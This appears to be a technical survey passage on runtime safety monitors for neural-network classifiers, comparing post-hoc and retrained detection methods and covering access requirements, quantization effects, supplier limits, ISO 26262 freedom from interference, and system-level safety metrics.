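The survey by Ferreira and colleagues gives the main practical arguments against learning with rejection, which trains the model and its rejection part together. Any change to the rejection part means retraining the whole model, even for the many teams that now start from an openly available trained model. A separate monitor also lets safety engineers work independently of the data scientists who built the model, which makes the two parts less likely to share a blind spot. Ferreira and colleagues also note that joint training can improve performance on a specific task.

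Post-hoc monitors are more modular than SelectiveNet, which trains a network for a particular coverage. If an airline decides that a landing system may reject 10% of images instead of 5%, an engineer only has to move the post-hoc monitor's threshold. SelectiveNet's threshold can be moved too, but using the method as intended means training a new network.

How well a post-hoc monitor works still depends partly on how the network was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same ImageNet images with different recipes. Up to the accuracy of the standard recipe, about 76%, more accurate networks were generally easier to monitor for unfamiliar inputs. Above that, the average AUROC declined slightly. Detectors that reshape activations, including ReAct and SCALE, declined much more than average,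 while some others lost almost nothing.

Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to aggressive training techniques such as MixUp, which blends pairs of training images. These techniques compress the activations, so those for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. A supplier could therefore make a model both more accurate and harder to monitor. The monitor's builder can't correct this without asking for a different model.

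### Methods on the border

Several popular methods do more than observe the model, even though they leave its weights unchanged. They are easier to classify by which answer the rest of the system receives.

Monte Carlo dropout approximates Bayesian training with less computation. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, and engineers normally turn it off afterward. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the network several times on the same input. If five runs give "truck" probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.6, but the wide spread is a sign that the prediction may be unreliable. Ferreira and colleagues classify the method as an internal mechanism, along with Bayesian networks, while Schotschneider and colleagues classify it as an output monitor in a survey restricted to methods that do not modify the network.

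Each survey is partly right. The method changes no weights, but it needs a network with dropout layers, which the model's developer must include before training. Schotschneider and colleagues also describe output monitors as needing no access to internal layers, which doesn't fit a method that switches internal layers into a different mode. If the vehicle uses the answer from a normal run and the random runs take place on a copy, the method satisfies the definition of gray-box monitoring. But if the vehicle uses the average of the random runs, it relies on a different predictor from the one engineers tested.

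ReAct, the clipping step mentioned earlier, raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Suppose a category's logit is 0.5 times one activation plus 1.0 times another. Activations of 1.0 and 9.0 give a logit of 9.5, but clipping them at 3.0 reduces it to 3.5, so a single extreme value can no longer make the model look certain about an unfamiliar image. Krumpl and colleagues count ReAct as post-hoc because the weights stay the same, although they call its family "model enhancement". Ferreira and colleagues class truncated activations as monitoring of internal values, while Dario and colleagues list ReAct with scores based on outputs. The model's answer is unaffected as long as only the monitor uses the clipped logits.

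ODIN divides the logits by a large constant, called the temperature, which makes the softmax less extreme. It then shifts every pixel of the input slightly in the direction that raises the highest softmax value and runs the network again. The shift tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. ODIN needs a gradient and a second run, so an engineer with access only to recorded activations can't use it. It would still meet the criteria in both surveys and the runway paper, because the network's answer for the original image doesn't change.

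An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points. Disagreement among them indicates uncertainty. Ferreira and colleagues class ensembles as external monitors, which is reasonable if the original network supplies the answer and the others only check it. In many systems, though, the ensemble's average is used as the answer, so the ensemble replaces the monitored model. Either way, someone has to train the extra networks, even though the original needs no retraining.

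### When activations hide the difference

The strongest argument for retraining is that an unchanged network may discard information the monitor needs. Suppose an early layer computes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the watched layer keeps only their sum. A photograph of a cat gives (1, 3) and one of a dog gives (3, 1), so the watched layer contains 4 in both cases. The remaining layers use only this 4 and label both images "cat". The label is wrong for the dog, but a monitor that reads only the watched layer must either accept both answers or reject both.

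In general, let $\Phi(x)$ be the activations at the watched layer. If $\Phi(x_1) = \Phi(x_2)$, then

$$g(\Phi(x_1)) = g(\Phi(x_2))$$

for every monitor $g$ that reads only that layer, whether it uses boxes, distances or a trained probe. Reading later layers as well doesn't help, because the network computes them from the same activations.

Exact matches are rare in a large network, but partial overlap also limits a monitor. Let $\omega$ be the share that two distributions have in common: the distribution of activations when the model is wrong and the distribution when it is right. For any monitor of that layer,

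$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \leq 1 - \omega.$$

If the distributions overlap by 40%, a monitor that catches 90% of the errors must reject at least 30% of the correct answers.

Networks merge inputs in this way because training rewards them only for separating the categories they know. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls the result feature collapse, where the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same region of feature space as familiar ones. For example, Li and colleagues trained a classifier only on airplanes, cats and trucks. When they showed it dogs, the activations overlapped heavily with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

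Logits lose even more information. *CORE* (2026) points out that logits reflect only the part of the activations that the final layer uses. If that layer turns 512 activations into ten logits, the activations can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any logit.

To estimate how much information is missing, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real monitor gets such training data. On a difficult set of images, the oracle's AUROC was more than 0.05 below perfect even with the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data. The test doesn't show that this shortfall is irreducible for any method that uses those activations, as they claim, because a nonlinear classifier might separate images that a linear one can't, and the test covers only the last layer before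 the logits.

A gray-box monitor may also read earlier layers or the input. In the toy example, a monitor that reads $a$ and $b$ can tell the cat from the dog. In principle, the input is enough, since the model computes everything from it. But the monitor has to distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't. If it learns to tell cats from dogs by their pixels, it can do the model's job and could replace the model.

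*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of how far the reply holds. Yang and colleagues studied classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as satellite photographs or slides of colon tissue. Every image in the tissue training set has the features that mark it as a tissue slide, so those features don't help to distinguish one tissue category from another. Yang and colleagues prove that a network will discard such features entirely if it compresses its activations as far as possible while keeping what it needs for its categories. Real networks don't compress that far, but the colon classifier did have trouble recognizing photographs of textures or house numbers as foreign.

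A monitor then read the input through a separate copy of DINOv2 that had never been trained on the classifier's task. Each figure in the table is the percentage of familiar images that the monitor wrongly rejected when its threshold caught 95% of the unfamiliar ones, averaged over ten sets of familiar images, so lower is better.

| Monitor | New categories of the same kind of image | Different kinds of image |
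|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Nearest neighbor in the classifier's activations | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Nearest neighbor in the separate model's activations | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| Separate model first, then the classifier's activations | 64.3 | 2.5 |

Running the input through a second model almost solves the problem of detecting foreign images without changing the classifier. The second model is worse than the classifier's own activations at detecting new categories within the same kind of image, such as a tissue type missing from the training data. Combining the two keeps most of the benefit of each, but the combination still rejects nearly two thirds of familiar images when it has to catch new categories.

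Li and colleagues offer an explanation for why more information doesn't necessarily help. They found that computing the Mahalanobis distance from only the most informative directions in the activations raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, and an engineer doesn't know in advance which images the model will encounter. Using earlier layers and raw pixels adds many more directions to choose from.

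Retraining can separate inputs that an existing network merges, but only if the training encourages this. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* constrains the network so that different inputs keep different activations, and in its demonstration the familiar and unfamiliar images no longer overlapped. Ordinary training can have the opposite effect. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on the narrow datasets, the network gained information about its task but lost other information. In the test with different kinds of image, nearest-neighbor distance in its activations wrongly rejected 25.4% of familiar images, up from 0.9% before fine-tuning. In the test with new categories, the rate fell from 79.7% to 61.9%.

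### Retrained and post-hoc methods on the same tests

Joint training has shown little advantage for errors on familiar data. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets. They divided each method's error rate on the inputs it answered by the error rate from always guessing the most common category, so lower scores are better. On tasks with more than two categories, a plain softmax threshold scored 0.197 when it answered 99% of inputs and 0.127 when it answered 70%. An ensemble did slightly better, at 0.182 and 0.117. On two-category tasks, softmax improved from 0.488 to 0.363, while DG, the method with the extra output for abstaining, improved only from 0.615 to 0.564.

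At 99% coverage a method rejects almost nothing, so DG's poor starting figure mostly reflects a less accurate classifier. The ensemble's advantage also comes from accuracy. Both it and the single network cut their error by about 36% when they rejected more inputs, so the ensemble was no better at choosing what to reject. Most differences between methods were not statistically significant, and 8 to 14 methods tied for first, depending on the setting. Keeping the error estimate separate was not always better. Two of the worst methods on tasks with many categories train a separate error estimator, but they reserve half the training data for it, which probably weakens the classifier.

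Selective methods can also reject rare categories more often than common ones. On seven datasets with one rare category, that category's share of the inputs SelectiveNet answered at 70% coverage fell to 37.5% of its normal share. If one scan in ten showed a tumor, for example, fewer than one in 25 of the answered scans would. For 11 of the 18 methods, the share fell below half its normal level. A system can therefore have a low error rate on the inputs it answers while disproportionately rejecting the cases that matter most.

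Outlier training has a stronger record for unfamiliar inputs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under the same rules and kept the outlier categories used in training separate from those used in testing. The table shows AUROCs first for unfamiliar images similar to the training data, then for very different ones. ImageNet-200 is a 200-category subset of ImageNet. Outlier exposure uses softmax confidence as its score, so comparing the first and third columns isolates the effect of retraining.

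| Familiar images | Softmax, standard training | Best post-hoc score | Outlier exposure | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.906 / 0.935 | 0.948 / 0.960 | 95.1% to 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.811 / 0.829 | 0.883 / 0.814 | 77.3% to 76.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.837 / 0.939 | 0.848 / 0.890 | 86.4% to 85.8% |

Outlier exposure was better than every post-hoc score on similar images in all three rows, by a wide margin on the two CIFAR sets. On very different images, it was best only for CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet-200 it did slightly worse than softmax without retraining. The comparison favors post-hoc methods in one way, because the best score in each cell was picked after the test and no single score was best in every cell. In the CIFAR rows, it also favors outlier exposure, because the training outliers and some of the similar test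 images came from ImageNet, although their categories were different.

Training on synthetic outliers helped much less. On CIFAR-10, VOS scored 0.877 and 0.908, almost the same as the energy score on a normally trained network (0.876 and 0.912). On the full ImageNet-1K collection, the best post-hoc scores reached 0.782 on similar images and 0.957 on very different ones, compared with 0.765 and 0.922 for the best results from retrained networks. Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier exposure there because it is hard to find training outliers that don't overlap with the test images. An earlier version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), also found that retraining without extra data generally did not beat post-hoc methods.

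The small loss of accuracy in the table covers only ordinary images. Li and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure on altered images of familiar objects, and its accuracy was more than 10% lower than that of a normally trained network. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions for a wide range of unusual images seems to make it worse at recognizing familiar objects in unusual views. This is a serious drawback for a car, which has to keep recognizing pedestrians in fog and at dusk. A post-hoc monitor may reject too many such images, but it leaves the network's predictions unchanged, and an engineer can loosen the threshold.

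### Does an unchanged model keep its certification?

Schotschneider and colleagues cite no rule or case for their claim that an unaltered network keeps its certification. The claim is doubtful as a general statement, because regulators usually approve a whole product rather than a set of weights.

Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment to show that it meets the law's requirements. Article 3 defines such a modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition does not depend on whether the model's weights change. Adding an unplanned monitor that rejects a tenth of a system's answers could qualify if it affects compliance,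 while retraining that the provider planned and documented from the start might not. The Act explicitly excludes such planned changes for systems that continue to learn in service. It leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own approval rules.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended modifications, how the maker will develop and test them, and their possible effects. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can retrain a model within the plan's limits without a new application. For other software changes to devices cleared through the FDA's common 510(k) route, makers following the 2017 guidance decide whether a new submission is needed partly by considering whether the change creates a new risk control measure for a situation that could cause significant harm.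 A safety monitor is usually meant to be such a measure. Adding one could therefore require a new submission even if every weight stays the same, while retraining under an authorized plan would not.

Under European aviation rules, a change to an approved aircraft design is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on reliability or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. All other changes are major, and both kinds need approval. A monitor that withholds runway positions during a landing would change how the landing system behaves, so an applicant would probably struggle to argue that adding one is a minor change. This is much less of a problem if the monitor is part of the design from the start, as EASA assumes in the monitoring objectives of its concept paper.

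Leaving the network unchanged preserves much of the evidence about it, because test results for the network alone remain valid as long as the monitor doesn't slow or disturb it on shared hardware. The applicant still has to show that the monitor works and that the combined system is safe, but doesn't have to retest the network from scratch, as would normally be necessary after retraining.

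## What access does the monitor need, and who can get it?

If a monitor leaves the network unchanged, the network's owner doesn't have to retrain it. Few of the monitors described so far can be attached to any finished network and simply switched on, although Schotschneider and colleagues write that monitors of this kind can offer "plug-and-play compatibility". Someone first has to fit the monitor to the particular network, and in operation the monitor needs readings from that network for every input. The company that runs the system may be unable to do the fitting or supply the readings.

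### Building a monitor and running it

Fitting a monitor can require examples of normal operation, the correct answers for those examples, examples that the model gets wrong, and a copy of the model that the builder can run. This copy can run slowly on a laboratory computer. In operation, the monitor needs live values from the deployed model quickly enough for the system to react. Some monitors also need gradients or extra runs of the model.

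The table lists these needs for the main families of monitor. Every family except the first also needs a runnable copy of the model. The last column roughly estimates how much data the monitor must store for a watched layer of 512 neurons, ten categories and 50,000 recorded examples, at four bytes per number. The estimate assumes ten boxes per category, and one bit per neuron for patterns.

| Monitor | Normal examples | Correct answers | Known failures | Live readings | Extra runs | Gradients | Stored data |
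|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on image statistics | Yes | No | No | Input | No | No | A few numbers |
| Softmax confidence | For the threshold | No | No | Output probabilities | No | No | One number |
| Energy | For the threshold | No | No | Logits | No | No | One number |
| Boxes | Yes | Yes | Optional | Watched layer | No | No | 0.4 MB |
| On-off patterns | Yes | Yes | No | Watched layer | No | No | 3.2 MB |
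| Mahalanobis distance, basic | Yes | Yes | No | Watched layer | No | No | 1.1 MB |
| Mahalanobis distance, with input shift and layer weights | Yes | Yes | Unfamiliar images | Several layers | One | Yes | 1.1 MB per layer |
| Nearest neighbor | Yes | No | No | Watched layer | No | No | 102 MB |
| Trained probe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Watched layer | No | No | 2 KB |
| Comparison with a second model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Several layers and the input | One, of the second model | No | A second network |
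| Monte Carlo dropout | For the threshold | No | No | Output | Several | No | One number |
| ODIN | For the threshold | No | No | Logits | One | Yes | One number |
| Mirrored input | For the threshold | No | No | Output | One | No | One number |

Softmax confidence needs the least setup. It works with any classifier that returns probabilities, and the builder only has to choose a threshold, though that takes a sample of normal inputs. Monitors that read a watched layer need more setup, and what they record normally applies to only one network. The 17th neuron in one network doesn't generally correspond to the 17th neuron in another, even if both learned from the same images, so the monitor has to be fitted again whenever the network is replaced or retrained. A trained probe stores very little but is among the hardest monitors to build, because someone has to collect and label the model's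 failures.

Schotschneider and colleagues say they consider only monitors that need no training-time data, but their survey includes the box monitor of Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, which consists of ranges recorded on training data. They may mean only that the monitors play no part in training the network. Their claim holds better for output-reading monitors, which they describe as needing no training data.

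*Monitizer* (2024) presents a tool that automates some of the fitting. It has a library of 19 monitors and adjusts a monitor's settings to objectives the user specifies, for example by trying settings at random or on a grid. The user still has to provide the network and suitable data.

Building a monitor can require far more access than running it. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for errors caused by memory faults or degraded images. For each convolutional layer, the monitor sums the activations in each channel and takes 11 percentiles of the sums, from the lowest to the highest. It compares these with the ranges recorded on a fifth of the training data. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the results, then determines whether to raise an alarm.

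Geissler and colleagues needed failures to train the tree, so they caused them by flipping single bits in the memory that held the network's weights or activations. They also added noise or blur to the images or reduced their contrast. This required a copy of the model that they could damage. The version for the object detector YOLOv3 first used 825 values from 75 layers, but they found that two values from two layers were nearly as good, with recall falling from 98.4% to 96.7%. In operation, such a monitor needs a tiny fraction of the access its builders had.

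Timing rules out some methods. If a car processes ten images a second and its network takes 40 milliseconds per image, there is time for only one extra run before the next image arrives. Ten runs of Monte Carlo dropout, one after another, would take 400 milliseconds, during which four more images would arrive. Gradients are often unavailable too, because software for running trained networks on embedded chips usually leaves out the backward calculation that produces them.

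### Getting the activations out

During development, it is easy to read a layer's output. Frameworks such as PyTorch let an engineer attach a hook, a function that runs whenever the layer does and receives its output. The hook can compute a score immediately, so the program doesn't have to store every activation.

Hooks don't always reach every layer. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a method that intercepts the inputs to a network's linear layers, but the method works only if the program calls each layer in the normal way. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the method could not reach the activations of 24 of the 72 linear layers. An engineer could still read and change those layers' weights, so access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee easy access to its activations.

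How much a monitor slows a network depends mostly on the network's size. On a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, the reduced monitors that Geissler and colleagues built added between 0.3% and 1.6% to the running time of object detectors. They added 10.7% for the image classifier ResNet-50 and 53.8% for AlexNet, a small, older classifier, because those networks need less computation per image. The percentages could be quite different on a vehicle's computer.

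A finished product may not allow hooks. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) proposes that developers place "pre-designed probes" in the product's code or hardware to pass information about its internal states to the monitor. These probes are measuring points, and calling them "tap points" would avoid confusion with the small trained classifiers also called probes. The developers have to choose them before the product ships, so a company that buys the product can monitor only the layers the developers exposed.

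Even Kaakai and Raffi didn't use internal states in their reported application. They monitored a Renault model that classifies photographs of welds as compliant or non-compliant. Their monitor treated the model as a black box and checked each photograph for brightness and blur. In a test on 11,000 images, the monitor caught 90% to 100% of the badly degraded ones, depending on the type of degradation, but 21% to 32% of its alarms were false. The test didn't measure how often the model misclassified welds.

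*TERMon* describes a monitor that takes eight numbers from four fixed tap points and derives their normal ranges from 50,000 training images. The stored ranges take up only 5,760 bits. Once the eight numbers arrive, the circuit decides in two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at its top speed.

More tap points would not have solved this monitor's main weakness, which is unfamiliar images. For comparison, the researchers computed a Mahalanobis distance from the same eight numbers, and it caught 4.9% of photographs of house numbers at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding the average activation of every channel in all three convolutional layers, for a total of 232 numbers, raised the detection rate to only 5.4%. A monitor that read individual activations instead of channel averages might have done better.

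### What compiling and quantization change

Before running a trained network on an embedded chip, developers usually convert it to a form that runs faster and uses less memory. This conversion can remove the values a monitor was built to read.

One common step concerns batch normalization, a layer that rescales the output of the layer before it. A convolution computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ from its input $x$, and batch normalization then computes

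$$\gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where all four constants are fixed once training ends. Both steps are linear, so developers can merge them into one convolution with weights $\gamma w / \sigma$ and constant $\gamma (b - \mu)/\sigma + \beta$. *Real-Time Smart Self-Mixing Interferometry Sensor With Embedded Neural Network* (2026) describes a network for a laser sensor whose developers did this before putting it on a microcontroller.

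The network's answers stay the same, apart from rounding, but it no longer computes $z$. Suppose $\mu = 5$, $\sigma = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and a box monitor has recorded values of $z$ between 4 and 8. An ordinary image that used to give $z = 7$ now gives 1 at the output of the merged convolution. A monitor attached to that convolution would raise an alarm on this image and most other normal ones. Merging would not have affected a monitor that had read the value after normalization from the start.

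Compilers also merge longer chains of operations, a step called fusion. *te-comp* (2026) presents a compiler for microcontrollers that replaces the 11 small operations of a different kind of normalization with a single one. In a small language model with 17 such normalizations, this removes 170 intermediate results. A monitor would rarely need them, since the final result of each normalization is still available. Fusion matters to a monitor when the compiler merges the watched layer with the operations that follow it.

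*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes the compiler for Google's TPU chips, where some fused blocks contain thousands of operations. Intermediate values stay in fast memory on the chip and never reach main memory, so ordinary debugging tools can't read them. Alam, Hossain and Ahmed (2026) found in *DFIT* that manufacturers' tools for other specialized chips report little beyond totals, such as how busy the chip is. Their own tool uses files left behind by the compilers to work out which operations ran. The resulting list helps find bottlenecks but can't replace live activations.

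An engineer who controls the compiling can expose the watched layer's values by declaring the layer an additional output. The chip then has to write those values to memory for every input, and the compiler may have to split a fused block, which can slow the network down and slightly change its rounding. The weights stay the same, so the monitor still counts as gray-box. But the compiled program differs from the one engineers tested without a monitor, so they need to repeat some of the tests.

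Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits. In a common eight-bit version, the program divides each activation $x$ by a fixed scale $s$, rounds the result to the nearest whole number between −128 and 127, and treats that number times $s$ as the new activation. With $s = 0.1$, an activation of 1.84 becomes 1.8, which moves it inside the truck box from the earlier example, whose first range ended at 1.8. The largest value this version can represent is 12.7, so an activation of 40 becomes 12.7, and a monitor that looks for extreme values can no longer distinguish it from the highest normal ones.

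Quantization can affect a monitor much more than it affects the model's answers. In the retrieval experiments, eight-bit weights and activations changed only 6% or 7% of classifications, but they changed which stored item was found to be most similar to a new one in 52% or 53% of cases. A nearest-neighbor monitor does a similar search, but it uses the distance to a neighbor, not the neighbor's identity, and that distance may change little when several stored examples are about equally close. Still, the monitor's builder can't assume that a threshold set on the original network will work on the quantized one.

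Quantization can also change which inputs the model gets wrong. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that storing weights in four bits left accuracy on ordinary test images nearly unchanged but lowered one network's accuracy on sketches by about four percentage points. A probe trained on the original network's failures would not have seen the new ones. The effect isn't always harmful. For models that link images and text, *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that careful eight-bit quantization widened the gap in average confidence between familiar and unfamiliar inputs by almost a fifth, while careless quantization made the two groups overlap more.

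*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) recommends testing a model on the hardware it will run on, because a different number format can affect its accuracy. Similarly, a monitor's builder should record normal activations from the compiled and quantized network, and record them again whenever the compiler or number format changes. Access to the original PyTorch network is therefore not enough.

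### What suppliers let practitioners see

Many companies buy their models from someone else. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. Eight came from five companies in areas such as cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and two were academic researchers with industry experience. Four of the ten said they could treat the model only as a black box, with no access to its inner states. One of them, who develops and tests automated driving functions, explained, "we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us".

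Heyn and colleagues conclude that intellectual property protection is one cause of the lack of access, and they recommend avoiding restrictive protection. They knew of no study on how such protection affects the ability to monitor a model. Their own evidence is thin, since the paper quotes only one person on suppliers, and ten interviews can't show how common the problem is. The complaint about black boxes also seems to mix lack of access with lack of understanding. The same interviewee called a neural network "a black box in itself" because nobody knows why it does what it does. A gray-box monitor doesn't need that understanding. For example, a box monitor needs a neuron's values to record their range, but nobody has to know what the neuron responds to.

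A supplier could expose one layer's activations and deliver finished boxes in place of the training images, without giving away much else. The customer would then have to trust that the boxes came from suitable data. Alternatively, the customer could run its own labeled images through the network and build the boxes itself. This takes more work, but fresh images can be a better record of normal operation, because a network may behave differently on the images it learned from. A nearest-neighbor monitor suits the first arrangement less well, because the supplier would have to hand over the activations for every training image.

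Access to the activations helps little if the vehicle's computer can't process them. Interviewees described tight limits on computing power and memory, and said that monitoring can make it harder to meet timing requirements. One suggested putting the monitor on a separate device next to the main one. Monitors vary enormously in how much memory they need. Sharifi and colleagues built one that forecasts a safety metric with a neural network, and it used up to 700 megabytes. That is 17.5% of the memory of a Jetson Nano, a small computer for running neural networks, and far more than any microcontroller has.

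### Keeping the monitor and the model apart

A separate device would also help meet another requirement the interviewees raised. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of electronics in cars, assigns components an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) based on how dangerous their failure would be. Components that don't need an ASIL are marked QM, for quality management. A safety manager told Heyn and colleagues that a design with both kinds of component has to achieve freedom from interference. Typically, the monitor has an ASIL and the model is QM.

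Freedom from interference means that no failure in one component makes another fail in a way that could violate a safety requirement. ISO 26262 calls such a chain a cascading failure, as quoted in Haworth's *A question about ISO26262* (2017). TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021) lists the standard's three routes for interference: timing and execution, memory, and exchange of information. A monitor that reads activations is exposed to interference through all three.

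- If the model hangs, the activations never arrive. The monitor needs its own clock and has to treat a missing or late reading as an alarm.
- If the two programs share memory, a fault in the model's program could overwrite the monitor's stored ranges. Hardware protection can prevent this by giving the monitor a private area and letting it read the model's data but not write to it.
- The activations themselves can be corrupt. A damaged weight can produce the special value NaN ("not a number"), and any comparison with NaN counts as false. A monitor that raises an alarm when a value is below the minimum or above the maximum will therefore let NaN through. One that raises an alarm unless the value lies between the two will catch it.

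A monitor can also interfere with the network it watches. Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems* notes that a component with a high ASIL can disturb one with a lower ASIL, for example by taking its processing time. A monitor that delays the network's answer about a pedestrian could itself cause an accident. Kaakai and Raffi's design principles, from a French research program with Airbus, Renault and other companies, require that a monitor not have an unacceptable effect on the system's safety.

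Dedicated hardware gives a monitor only partial protection if its readings come from another processor. In the *TERMon* prototype, only the final comparison runs in a separate circuit. The network and the calculation of the eight numbers run on an ordinary processor, so a fault there could corrupt the numbers before the circuit receives them. The researchers exclude such faults from the threats they consider, but note that the calculation could move into hardware too.

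Independence is a stricter condition than freedom from interference. According to Embitel's *How important is dependent failure analysis in ISO 26262*, it also rules out common-cause failures that would defeat a safety goal. In a common-cause failure, one event disables both components, even though neither affects the other. When two failures $A$ and $B$ are independent in the statistical sense,

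$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B).$$

Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of images and its monitor misses 10% of those errors. An undetected error then occurs on one image in 1,000. An engineer who measured the 10% on clear images can't use this result in fog, because fog may make the model wrong more often and its activations less informative. In the runway experiment, for example, the heaviest noise disturbed both the detector and the monitor that read its logits, and this monitor accepted a wrong answer on about three quarters of all images.

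No amount of separate memory or processing would have changed that figure, because the hardware was working correctly. ISO 26262 doesn't really cover this case, since Part 9 (ISO, 2018) excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 deals with systems that are dangerous even though nothing in them is faulty. A monitor can therefore be free from interference in the sense of ISO 26262 and still fail together with the model.

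Shared data can have the same effect. If the people who labeled the training images marked every trailer as a truck, the network will learn the mistake and a box monitor will record the resulting activations as normal. Ashmore and colleagues list as an open problem how independent two models can be when trained on the same data.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) formally analyzes vehicles in which a simpler safety layer guards a machine-learning layer and also uses some of its results. The safety layer keeps its guarantees if the information it borrows comes from an independent function. Lane detection and obstacle detection, for example, use the same sensors, but neither depends on the other's output, so a safety layer could use the lane detector's results when it checks for obstacles. A gray-box monitor that checks an obstacle detector by reading the same detector's activations wouldn't meet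 this condition.

Reading a model's internals is therefore compatible with freedom from interference if engineers design the connection carefully, but it makes the monitor's independence very hard to argue. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing safety requirements between the model and the monitor, partly because one interviewee objected to putting the whole burden on the monitor. ISO 26262 lets engineers split a demanding requirement between two components with lower ASILs only if the components are sufficiently independent, so a gray-box monitor would be a weak candidate for such a split. It is safer to count only the errors the monitor catches in tests under conditions that also disturb the model, and to add a check that doesn't use the model's internals.

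### Models behind a paid interface

A company that uses a model through a paid interface has even less access than one that buys it from a supplier. The provider runs the model on its own computers, so it can read every activation, and it usually has the training data too. The customer receives only an answer to each input, unless the provider chooses to return more, such as the probabilities behind the answer.

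With a full list of probabilities, a customer can compute softmax confidence but not energy, because softmax discards the overall level of the logits. If the interface returns only the answer, the customer can still send altered versions of the same input and check whether the answers agree, as the mirrored-image test does. Each extra query takes time and costs money. The provider may also replace the model, and the customer's old threshold may then be wrong. These limits don't apply when the weights are public, because the customer can run its own copy and read any internal value, although it may still lack the training data.

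Outside evaluators face the same obstacle, and Casper and colleagues proposed ways around it in 2024. With what they call de facto white-box access, an evaluator can run any analysis on the model through an interface but can't copy its weights. In one version, the evaluator gets unrestricted access to a mock model and mock data and uses them to write and test the analysis, which the developer then runs on the real model. Someone building a monitor could use the same arrangement to obtain boxes or train a probe without having a copy of the model.

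Casper and colleagues warn that even without direct access to the weights, an evaluator may be able to reconstruct them from the products of weights and activations. If a product is 1.5 and the activation is 3, the weight must be 0.5. Activations alone can be enough if they come from neighboring layers. For example, a neuron with 512 inputs has 512 weights and one constant. Its values before the ReLU on 513 suitable examples, together with the activations that feed into it, give enough equations to solve for all of them. A provider therefore has a reason to expose only a single layer, or only a score computed from it. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request, and they consider how to design a secure but flexible interface an open research problem.

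Their other main proposal is to have evaluators work with the full model in a secure room on the developer's premises. They compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, would further lower the risk of leaks.

Casper and colleagues designed these arrangements for audits, which end after a few days or weeks. They would also work for building a monitor, but a monitor in operation has to read activations for every input as long as the system is in use. The provider must therefore either send out activations continuously or run the monitor on its own computers. Running the monitor on the provider's computers protects the weights better and avoids the delay of sending large amounts of data. It also lets the provider control whether the monitor runs, which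 version of the model it was fitted to, and whether anyone else receives its alarms.

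## How much safety does a monitor add to a working system, and at what cost?

A monitor can have all the access it needs and still add little safety to the system it protects. Its detection rate and AUROC measure how well it separates the model's wrong answers from right ones, but not how often the model is wrong or what the system does after an alarm.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

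Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that take the whole system into account. In the simplest version, the model's answer $f(x_i)$ to each of $n$ test inputs is either right or wrong, and the monitor either accepts it ($m(x_i) = 0$) or rejects it ($m(x_i) = 1$). If $y_i$ is the true answer, the measures are

$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) \neq y_i,\ m(x_i) = 1\},$$

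$$\text{residual hazard} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) \neq y_i,\ m(x_i) = 0\},$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i,\ m(x_i) = 1\},$$

where # stands for "the number of". Safety gain is the share of all inputs on which the monitor stops an error, residual hazard the share on which an error gets through, and availability cost the share on which the system loses a correct answer.

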